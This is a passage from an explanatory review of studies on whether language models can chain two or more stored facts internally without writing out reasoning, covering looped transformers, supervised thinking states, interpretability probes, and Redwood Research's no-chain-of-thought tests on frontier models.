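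They turned their eight-layer network into a looped one by giving the upper four layers the same parameters as the lower four. They also tried a network built like Llama, and they trained both kinds on English text from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts about real entities. The columns show which of the two facts also took part in two-hop training examples:

| Network and data | Both facts | Second only | First only | Neither |
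|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, symbols | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, Wikidata text | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata text | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The ordinary eight-layer network scored almost zero on symbols in the last two columns. The looped networks had trained on many other two-hop questions, so they learned a general way to combine facts and applied it to facts that had appeared only individually in training.

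The scores depend on the network's depth. In a comparison of networks with 4, 8, 16 and 24 layers, the deeper ones learned faster and scored higher, while the 4-layer network reached only about 10% on questions where neither fact was practised. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues report about 80% for "second only" and 60% for "neither" with the shared-parameter model, so the 97% and 84% may come from a deeper network.

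The Wikidata results are the closest that looped networks have come to the persona tests, but the scores are totals for the whole collection, with no separate result for questions about people. Part of the 66% could also come from guessing, because real facts have regularities that a network can exploit, and Zhang and colleagues list no ordinary transformer's scores for comparison.

They also tested whether the benefit comes from giving the upper layers access to the facts. Without sharing any parameters, they trained the upper four layers directly on the single facts, feeding in the symbols as if these layers were the bottom of the network. Accuracy rose to almost 100% when only the first fact was practised, but only to 4% when neither was, and it fell from over 80% to about 6% when only the second was. Training the two halves separately on the single facts raised the 4% to 15% and the 6%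 to 25%. Teaching the upper layers the facts therefore helps a lot, but sharing parameters works better, probably because it also keeps the representations consistent.

In this experiment, the looped network trained for 87 hours, about a third of the ordinary network's 263, and had half as many layers of parameters to store. It uses as much computation to answer a question as an ordinary eight-layer network. The main drawback is that developers would normally have to build the loop into the architecture before training.

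### More passes for longer chains

Kohli and colleagues used a block of four layers and varied the number of passes through it. A network with one pass is an ordinary four-layer transformer, and it never learned to combine facts that hadn't appeared in two-hop examples. With two passes, the network learned to do so after about 7,000 rounds through the training data, and with four passes, after about 2,000.

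The network learned in three stages. It first memorised the training examples, within about 100 rounds, without clearly representing the bridge entity. The bridge entity became readable in the second stage, grokking, when the network began to answer new questions about practised facts. In the third, it began to combine unpractised facts, but only after its accuracy on those new questions was almost perfect. An experimenter who stopped after the second stage would conclude that looping doesn't solve the problem.

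For unpractised facts, the bridge entity also became readable only from layer 7 onwards in this study's ordinary eight-layer network. That left almost no layers for the second lookup, even if those layers had stored the fact. Earlier experiments found the bridge entity at layer 5, so this delay may not be general. Looping removes the problem in either case, because the second pass starts again at the first layer.

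For longer chains, Kohli and colleagues created a world of 200 entities and 10 relations, with 15,000 training questions for each chain length. They started with two-hop questions and added questions one hop longer each time the network answered 95% of new questions correctly. One network needed over 1.3 million training steps to master chains of up to four hops, then fewer than 8,000 steps for each further hop up to about 20. It seems to have learned a general rule for following a chain, which it only had to apply more times for longer chains.

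A network could also follow longer chains than it had trained on when given more passes at test time. After training on chains of up to 12 hops, a network trained with six passes reached 14 hops, and one trained with eight passes reached 19 hops. Extra passes helped only networks trained with more than four passes.

Too many passes can make the network lose an answer it had already found, a problem known as overthinking. Kohli and colleagues measured the gap between the score of the right answer and that of its strongest rival. For every chain length, the gap grew with each pass up to a peak and then shrank. Longer chains had lower peaks, so the network was more likely to get them wrong. Varying the number of passes during training slowed the decline. It also helped to stop once the answer probabilities barely changed between passes and the network was confident enough in one answer.

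In an early version of this experiment, networks trained on chains of up to 40 hops appeared to answer 80-hop questions well, but they were using a shortcut. When the researchers replaced parts of a network's internal state, they found that its answer depended mainly on the last few relations. The shortcut worked because several entities in the dataset could lead to the same one, so chains that began with different entities tended to merge. The researchers then redesigned the world so that each relation leads every entity to a different one, as if no two people could have the same teacher. The results above come from this version, in which the last few relations are no longer enough to predict the answer.

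The results also depend on the parameters' starting values. The networks started with certain parameters set to zero, so each pass initially left the state unchanged. With the usual random starting values, five runs of the same network differed widely, and only some benefited from extra passes.

### Looped models at larger sizes

The four-layer block in these looped networks has only about 28 million parameters, and the networks of Kohli and colleagues take symbols rather than sentences as input. The researchers caution that the results may not carry over to large language models.

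Larger looped models exist, such as Ouro and the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn. Kohli and colleagues note that such models often outperform larger ordinary ones on common benchmarks. They cite two analyses of Huginn. One found little evidence of latent reasoning, but the other found that the model's internal states could be used to predict whether its answer would be right or wrong. Neither result shows whether Huginn can combine two invented facts about a person. Fine-tuning it on the Spouses data would be a more relevant test, especially if the experimenters also varied the number of passes.

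It may even be possible to add something like a loop to a finished model. Kohli and colleagues cite a method that improved accuracy on reasoning tasks by choosing which layers of a pretrained model to skip or repeat for each input, without changing the model's parameters. Repeating layers gives the model another chance to use a stored fact. But training without a loop doesn't push a model to make its outputs resemble its inputs, so the model may not be able to use facts about invented people when layers are repeated.

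### Feeding the bridge entity back as words

Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, also send intermediate results back to the bottom of the network, but they translate them into words first. They added two small modules to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters. With the question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", the method would work roughly like this:

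1. The model reads the question a few tokens at a time. By the end of "Russ's spouse", it has enough information to identify Hay.
2. A one-layer module reads the model's state near the top of the network and writes a short thought, such as "Hay". If there is nothing to work out yet, it writes nothing.
3. Another module compresses the thought into a fixed number of vectors and adds them to the next few tokens, just after the first layer.
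4. The model reads "born?" with this information included, and can look up Hay's birthplace with almost all its layers.

The thought never appears in the text that the model reads or the reply that the user sees. But training requires a written version of every thought and the point in the question where the model could first work it out. Amos and colleagues got these from a stronger language model or, for simple tasks, from fixed rules.

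The researchers compared the method with chain of thought, direct answers and two other ways of keeping the reasoning internal, iCoT and Coconut. iCoT gradually removes the written steps from the training examples. Coconut feeds the model's internal state back as input without translating it into words. In one version of the test, the facts were in the fine-tuning data. In the other, the researchers selected questions to match what the model already knew. Speeds are relative to chain of thought.

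| Method | Facts in fine-tuning data | Speed | Facts already known | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 54.8% | 1× | 43.1% | 1× |
| Thinking States | 54.9% | 1.19× | 43.1% | 1.23× |
| Direct answer | 33.5% | 1.89× | 31.9% | 2.03× |
| Coconut | 33.7% | 1.14× | 32.6% | 1.21× |
| iCoT | 28.8% | 1.59× | 36.3% | 1.80× |

Thinking States was as accurate as chain of thought in both versions and about 20% faster. Coconut also sends an internal result back to the bottom of the network, yet it hardly improved on direct answers. Translating the result into words, as Thinking States does, may make it usable for the second lookup, since the model learned its facts from words. But Thinking States also trains on the correct thoughts, whereas Coconut has to learn useful states from the final answers, and this could explain the difference just as well.

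Balesni and colleagues had tried supervising the bridge entity with the Spouses characters by training Llama to represent the spouse at layer 10, but this failed. Their approach left only the layers above layer 10 for the second lookup, while Thinking States gives the model nearly its full depth again. The two results are only loosely comparable, because Amos and colleagues used different questions and trained their models on solved two-hop questions with written steps.

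Even with chain of thought, the model got about half of the questions wrong, so many errors must have causes other than a failure to combine facts. The questions are in natural language, but there is no separate score for questions about people or facts that were never part of a two-hop training example, so it is unclear how well the method would do on the 243 test couples from the Spouses data.

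Thinking States needs training data with labelled steps, and it takes about 1.6 times as long as a direct answer. It is faster to train than Coconut because its training time stays nearly constant as the number of internal steps increases, while Coconut's grows with every step and is about ten times as long at ten steps.

Thinking States also isn't strictly latent reasoning, because the model writes down the bridge entity, though in a separate place. This is an advantage over looping for researchers who want to supervise models by reading their reasoning. They could read the word "Hay" in the thought, but they would need something like the logit lens to decode the list of numbers that a looped transformer passes back to its first layer.

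## Facts about real people: what large current models can do

Llama was trained on 60 short question-and-answer pairs about each Spouses test couple, whereas a large model is trained on thousands of documents about Stevie Wonder's songs, family and career. If the large model can answer two-hop questions about him directly, the failure with Russ and Hay may depend more on how the researchers taught the facts than on a general limit of language models.

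Experimenters can't control which facts about real people a model has read together. They can filter the questions instead, but only imperfectly, because developers rarely publish their training text. They can also look for the bridge entity inside the model, or ask questions so odd that nobody is likely to have written down the answer.

### Looking for Stevie Wonder inside Llama 2

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked inside three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They used 45,595 unfinished sentences of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Instead of counting correct answers, they tested each hop separately:

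1. For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and read off the probability of "Stevie". They then checked whether this probability was higher than with another song, such as "Thriller".
2. For the second hop, they changed the model's internal state slightly, in the direction that most increases the probability of "Stevie". They then checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to the one it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

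To measure how close two predictions are, they used

consistency = −½ × [H(p₁, p₂) + H(p₂, p₁)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the model's probabilities for the next word after the one-hop and two-hop sentences, respectively. H is the cross-entropy, which is large when one prediction gives a low probability to words that are likely under the other.

A model that didn't use the bridge entity would pass each test about half the time. The table gives the pass rates at the best layer.

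| Size of Llama 2 | First hop | Second hop |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 71% | 64% |
| 13 billion | 72% | 65% |
| 70 billion | 78% | 61% |

The first hop became more reliable as models grew larger, but the second did not. The researchers suggested that this could explain why the compositionality gap hadn't shrunk in larger GPT-3 models, and that it might reflect a fundamental limit of the architecture or the training.

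Both tests are lenient because any increase, however small, counts as a pass. The smallest model passed both on 46% of the sentences, compared with 25% expected by chance. But if the tests were unrelated, their separate pass rates of 71% and 64% would already give a joint rate of about 45%, so the 46% adds little to the separate results.

The evidence is stronger for some types of question. In 12 of the 52 types, the largest model passed both tests on more than 64% of the sentences. In one type that exceeded this threshold at every model size, the model has to name the national anthem of a country identified only by its president.

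### When the bridge entity comes too late

Biran and colleagues compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong although it had learned both facts. They used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they copied the model's internal state at "Imagine" into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the state represents. If the model wrote about John Lennon, they counted the first hop as successful.

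Across six models, they found the bridge entity in 46% to 75% of the correctly answered questions and in 41% to 78% of the failures. So the first hop often worked even when the final answer was wrong. When the model reached Yoko Ono, her name usually became readable at the last word of the question, in higher layers than Lennon's.

Biran and colleagues suspected that a model sometimes identifies Lennon too late, after it has passed the layers that could retrieve his spouse. They tested this by feeding a later state back to an earlier layer, which they call back-patching:

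1. Run the question and record the model's state at one word in a later layer, for example layer 15.
2. Run the same question again, but insert the recorded state at the same word in an earlier layer, such as layer 5.
3. Let the model continue from there and read its answer.

The model then goes through the layers in between again, starting from a state that may already contain Lennon. This resembles a looped transformer, except that nobody trained the model to work this way. The researchers tried many pairs of layers for each question and counted the failure as fixed if any pair gave the right answer. They did this both at the end of the first hop ("Imagine") and at the last word. The final column gives the better of the two results.

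| Model | Layer where the bridge entity appears, correct answers | Same, failures | Failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% |

These models evidently had the knowledge to answer many of the questions they failed. But a 32-layer network has 496 possible pairs of layers, so some of the fixes may be luck, especially where the right answer was already a close second. Biran and colleagues don't propose back-patching as a practical method, because only some pairs work and nobody knows in advance which ones.

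The direct evidence that the bridge entity appears too late is weaker. Llama 3 8B was the only model where the bridge entity appeared clearly later in failures than in successes, and in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier. In the Llama models, back-patching also worked better at the last word, where the second lookup happens, than at the end of the first hop. This fits the results from artificial facts, where the upper layers received the bridge entity but couldn't retrieve the second fact.

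### Why countries are easier than years

Neither study could rule out that the models had read some of the answers. Yang and colleagues filtered out questions that a model might answer by a shortcut, then measured how often a model answered directly and correctly when it knew both single facts. This rate is 100% minus the compositionality gap.

The best models tested, which date from 2024 or earlier, reached 80% when the bridge entity was a country but only 5% when it was a year. Models would therefore seem to combine facts well on a test made up only of country questions, but hardly at all on a test made up of year questions, such as the one about Scarlett Johansson's birth year and the Olympics.

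This difference may arise because the models often fail at the first hop when it leads to a year, even though they can state the year when asked for it. That fits the researchers' finding that the bridge entity appeared inside the models more often for the types of question with higher scores. The number of options can't explain the difference, since there are about 200 countries but most living celebrities were born within a span of 100 years.

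Exposure in training could explain both halves of the difference. Articles about a singer refer to her country through its language, cities and charts, but they may give her birth year only once. Text also goes from a country to its capital or currency more often than from a year to that year's Olympic host, which gives a model more practice at using facts about countries as second hops. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require counting such passages in the training text. Some of the 80% may also come from guesses that the filters missed, because a name often suggests a country but rarely a year.

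### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

A filter removes questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, whether or not the model uses it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how a model reaches its answer. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, as it completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

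They built a replacement model that imitates Haiku with 30 million "features", many of which stand for a recognisable concept such as Texas. They then traced which features activated which others. One route led from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Another led directly from Dallas to Austin.

The replacement is only an approximation, so the researchers tested the two-step route in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, those for Texas became weaker and the model named other state capitals. They then found the features for California by using the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they replaced the Texas features with these, Haiku answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on the direct link from Dallas, it would still have answered "Austin".

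Haiku therefore used the bridge entity even though a shortcut was available. Dallas and Austin occur together in many documents, so the filter that Yang and colleagues used would have removed this question, even though Haiku did some two-hop reasoning to answer it. Without the filter, however, a score doesn't show whether a model used the bridge entity or the shortcut.

This example shows that a production model can combine facts internally, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. The bridge entity here is also a US state, so the question is probably closer to the easy country questions than to the difficult ones about years.

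### Nikola Tesla and radon

An example of a multi-hop question is "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" Tesla died at 86, which is the atomic number of radon. Few people have had a reason to write about Tesla and radon together, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the answer.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a dataset of such questions and published his results around the start of 2026. Many of his questions use a number to link two unrelated facts, such as Tupac Shakur's age at death and the Miss America of a certain year. Others go through a US state or an award winner. The models had to give the answer at once, and he took several precautions:

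- Each type of question has many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%.
- He left out descriptions that work almost like names. "The 17th US president" is so closely tied to Andrew Johnson that a question about his birthday would have only one real hop.
- He checked the questions with Claude Opus 4.5. It answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first.

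He didn't search any training text, so the protection against memorised answers depends on how unusual the combinations are.

He also tried adding text with no information about the answer. He put the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, and the model then had to answer immediately. The table shows the scores with and without these numbers.

| Model and release date | Two hops | Two hops, with count | Three hops | Three hops, with count |
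|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions. Guessing might do as well on the three-hop questions. Newer models didn't always score higher. For example, Opus 4.5 scored lower than Opus 4.

Repeating the question several times helped about as much as the count. The numbers in the count are the same for every question, so they can't reveal the bridge entity, but the model can keep working on the question while it processes them. They don't add layers, so a result that appears only in an upper layer still comes too late. The extra text probably helps by giving the model more positions at which to retrieve a fact early enough.

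If a third hop were as difficult as the second, Gemini 3 Pro should answer about 36% (0.60 × 0.60) of the three-hop questions, and it answered 34%. By the same reasoning, it should answer about 22% of the four-hop questions, but every model was at or near chance on those. The comparison is rough because the different chain lengths use different facts. Still, the sudden drop suggests that models reach some limit after the third hop, and the number of layers is an obvious candidate.

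### One lookup after another

Another of Greenblatt's experiments separates recalling two facts from using one to find the next. It goes back to a prediction that Leo Gao made in January 2023, that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without writing out their reasoning. Gao proposed two test questions:

1. What is the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died?
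2. Which element's atomic number is the sum of Euler's age at death and the number of faces on a cube?

For the first question, the model can look up both numbers at the same time and add them (92 + 76 = 168). For the second, it has to add (76 + 6 = 82) before it can look up the element, which is lead. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered the first question correctly in all 128 attempts. On the second, Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time with the count, while Opus 4.5 failed every time.

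Larger sets of similar questions gave the same pattern. Opus 4.5 got 86% of the sums right but only 7% of the questions that asked for the element with that atomic number. Gemini 3 Pro got 89% and 36%. The sets don't use exactly the same facts, but that is unlikely to explain such large drops. The small transformers trained on artificial facts were similarly better at comparing two ages than at chaining two lookups.

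The hard part seems to be retrieving the facts from memory rather than following the chain. Greenblatt put tables with the possible facts for every hop into the prompt and repeated the question and the tables. Opus 4.5 then answered all two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. This task was easier because the model could match words in the tables, but it still had to connect up to four facts without writing out intermediate steps.

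### How reliable the Gemini scores are

Gemini 3 Pro has the highest scores, but they are the least certain, because Google doesn't let users turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the beginning of the model's reply and sent the request through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. This usually made Gemini answer immediately. If the service returned any reasoning, he counted the answer as wrong.

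In an earlier post about mathematics questions, Redwood Research warned that this method is unpredictable. Gemini produced reasoning about 1% of the time with some prompts and more than half the time with others. OpenRouter might also sometimes fail to return reasoning that took place, which would make the scores too high. Greenblatt put the chance that this seriously inflated the results at a little under 10%. He limited replies to 20 tokens, and the near-chance scores on four-hop questions also suggest that there was no hidden reasoning, since written reasoning would have made those questions much easier.

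The Claude scores don't have this problem, and they are also better than GPT-4's. So the claim that models have improved doesn't depend on Gemini, though the estimated size of the improvement does.

A 2026 follow-up, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, extends this work to newer models such as GPT-5.5. It tests models on 43 sets of tasks from different fields, which they have to complete without written reasoning. It then estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a person typically needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. This measures reasoning without written steps in general, so it can't be compared with the 60% on two-hop questions. Models released later in 2026 seem to have no published scores on Greenblatt's two-hop questions.

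### What could explain the improvement

Memorised answers could explain many of the successes in the early studies, since an article about Stevie Wonder's mother may well mention "Superstition". They are unlikely to explain Greenblatt's results. For example, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered one of his three-hop questions, about the motto of the US state whose number in the order of joining the union matches the atomic number of selenium. To answer from memory, the model would need to have read a text that connects the motto to selenium.

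Larger models may be better at combining facts, but the evidence is mixed. Llama 2 models didn't get better at the second hop between 7 and 70 billion parameters, whereas the compositionality gap in Llama 3 shrank with size. Balesni and colleagues also saw signs of improvement with scale, but the models may have memorised the answers to those questions. Companies don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro comes from size. Opus 4.5 is cheaper to use than Opus 4, so it may be smaller, which would fit its lower score.

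Size can't be the only cause, because Yang and colleagues saw the ability to combine facts emerge during pretraining, when a model's size stays the same. The text a model trains on must matter too. That text might include more passages that combine two facts, or it might present each fact in more contexts. Newer models may also have trained on more written reasoning, which often names a bridge entity and then continues from it.

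These two explanations are hard to separate in real text, because facts that occur often tend to occur in more combinations. When Greenblatt used only facts he expected to be better known, Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52%. This fits both explanations. The selection also left only two kinds of second lookup, which may have been easier for Opus 4. Gemini's score fell from 60% to 53%, although Greenblatt suspects this may be due to its erratic behaviour in the test.

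Experiments with invented characters could separate the explanations. One group of characters could appear in many contexts but never in a combined fact, and another in few contexts but many combined facts. Training models of several sizes on the same text would show how much size helps. A simpler first step would be to repeat the Spouses experiment with a model that does well on Greenblatt's questions. If the model still couldn't say where Russ's spouse was born, the progress with real people would depend on how models learn those facts in pretraining rather than on a general ability to combine any two facts they can recall.
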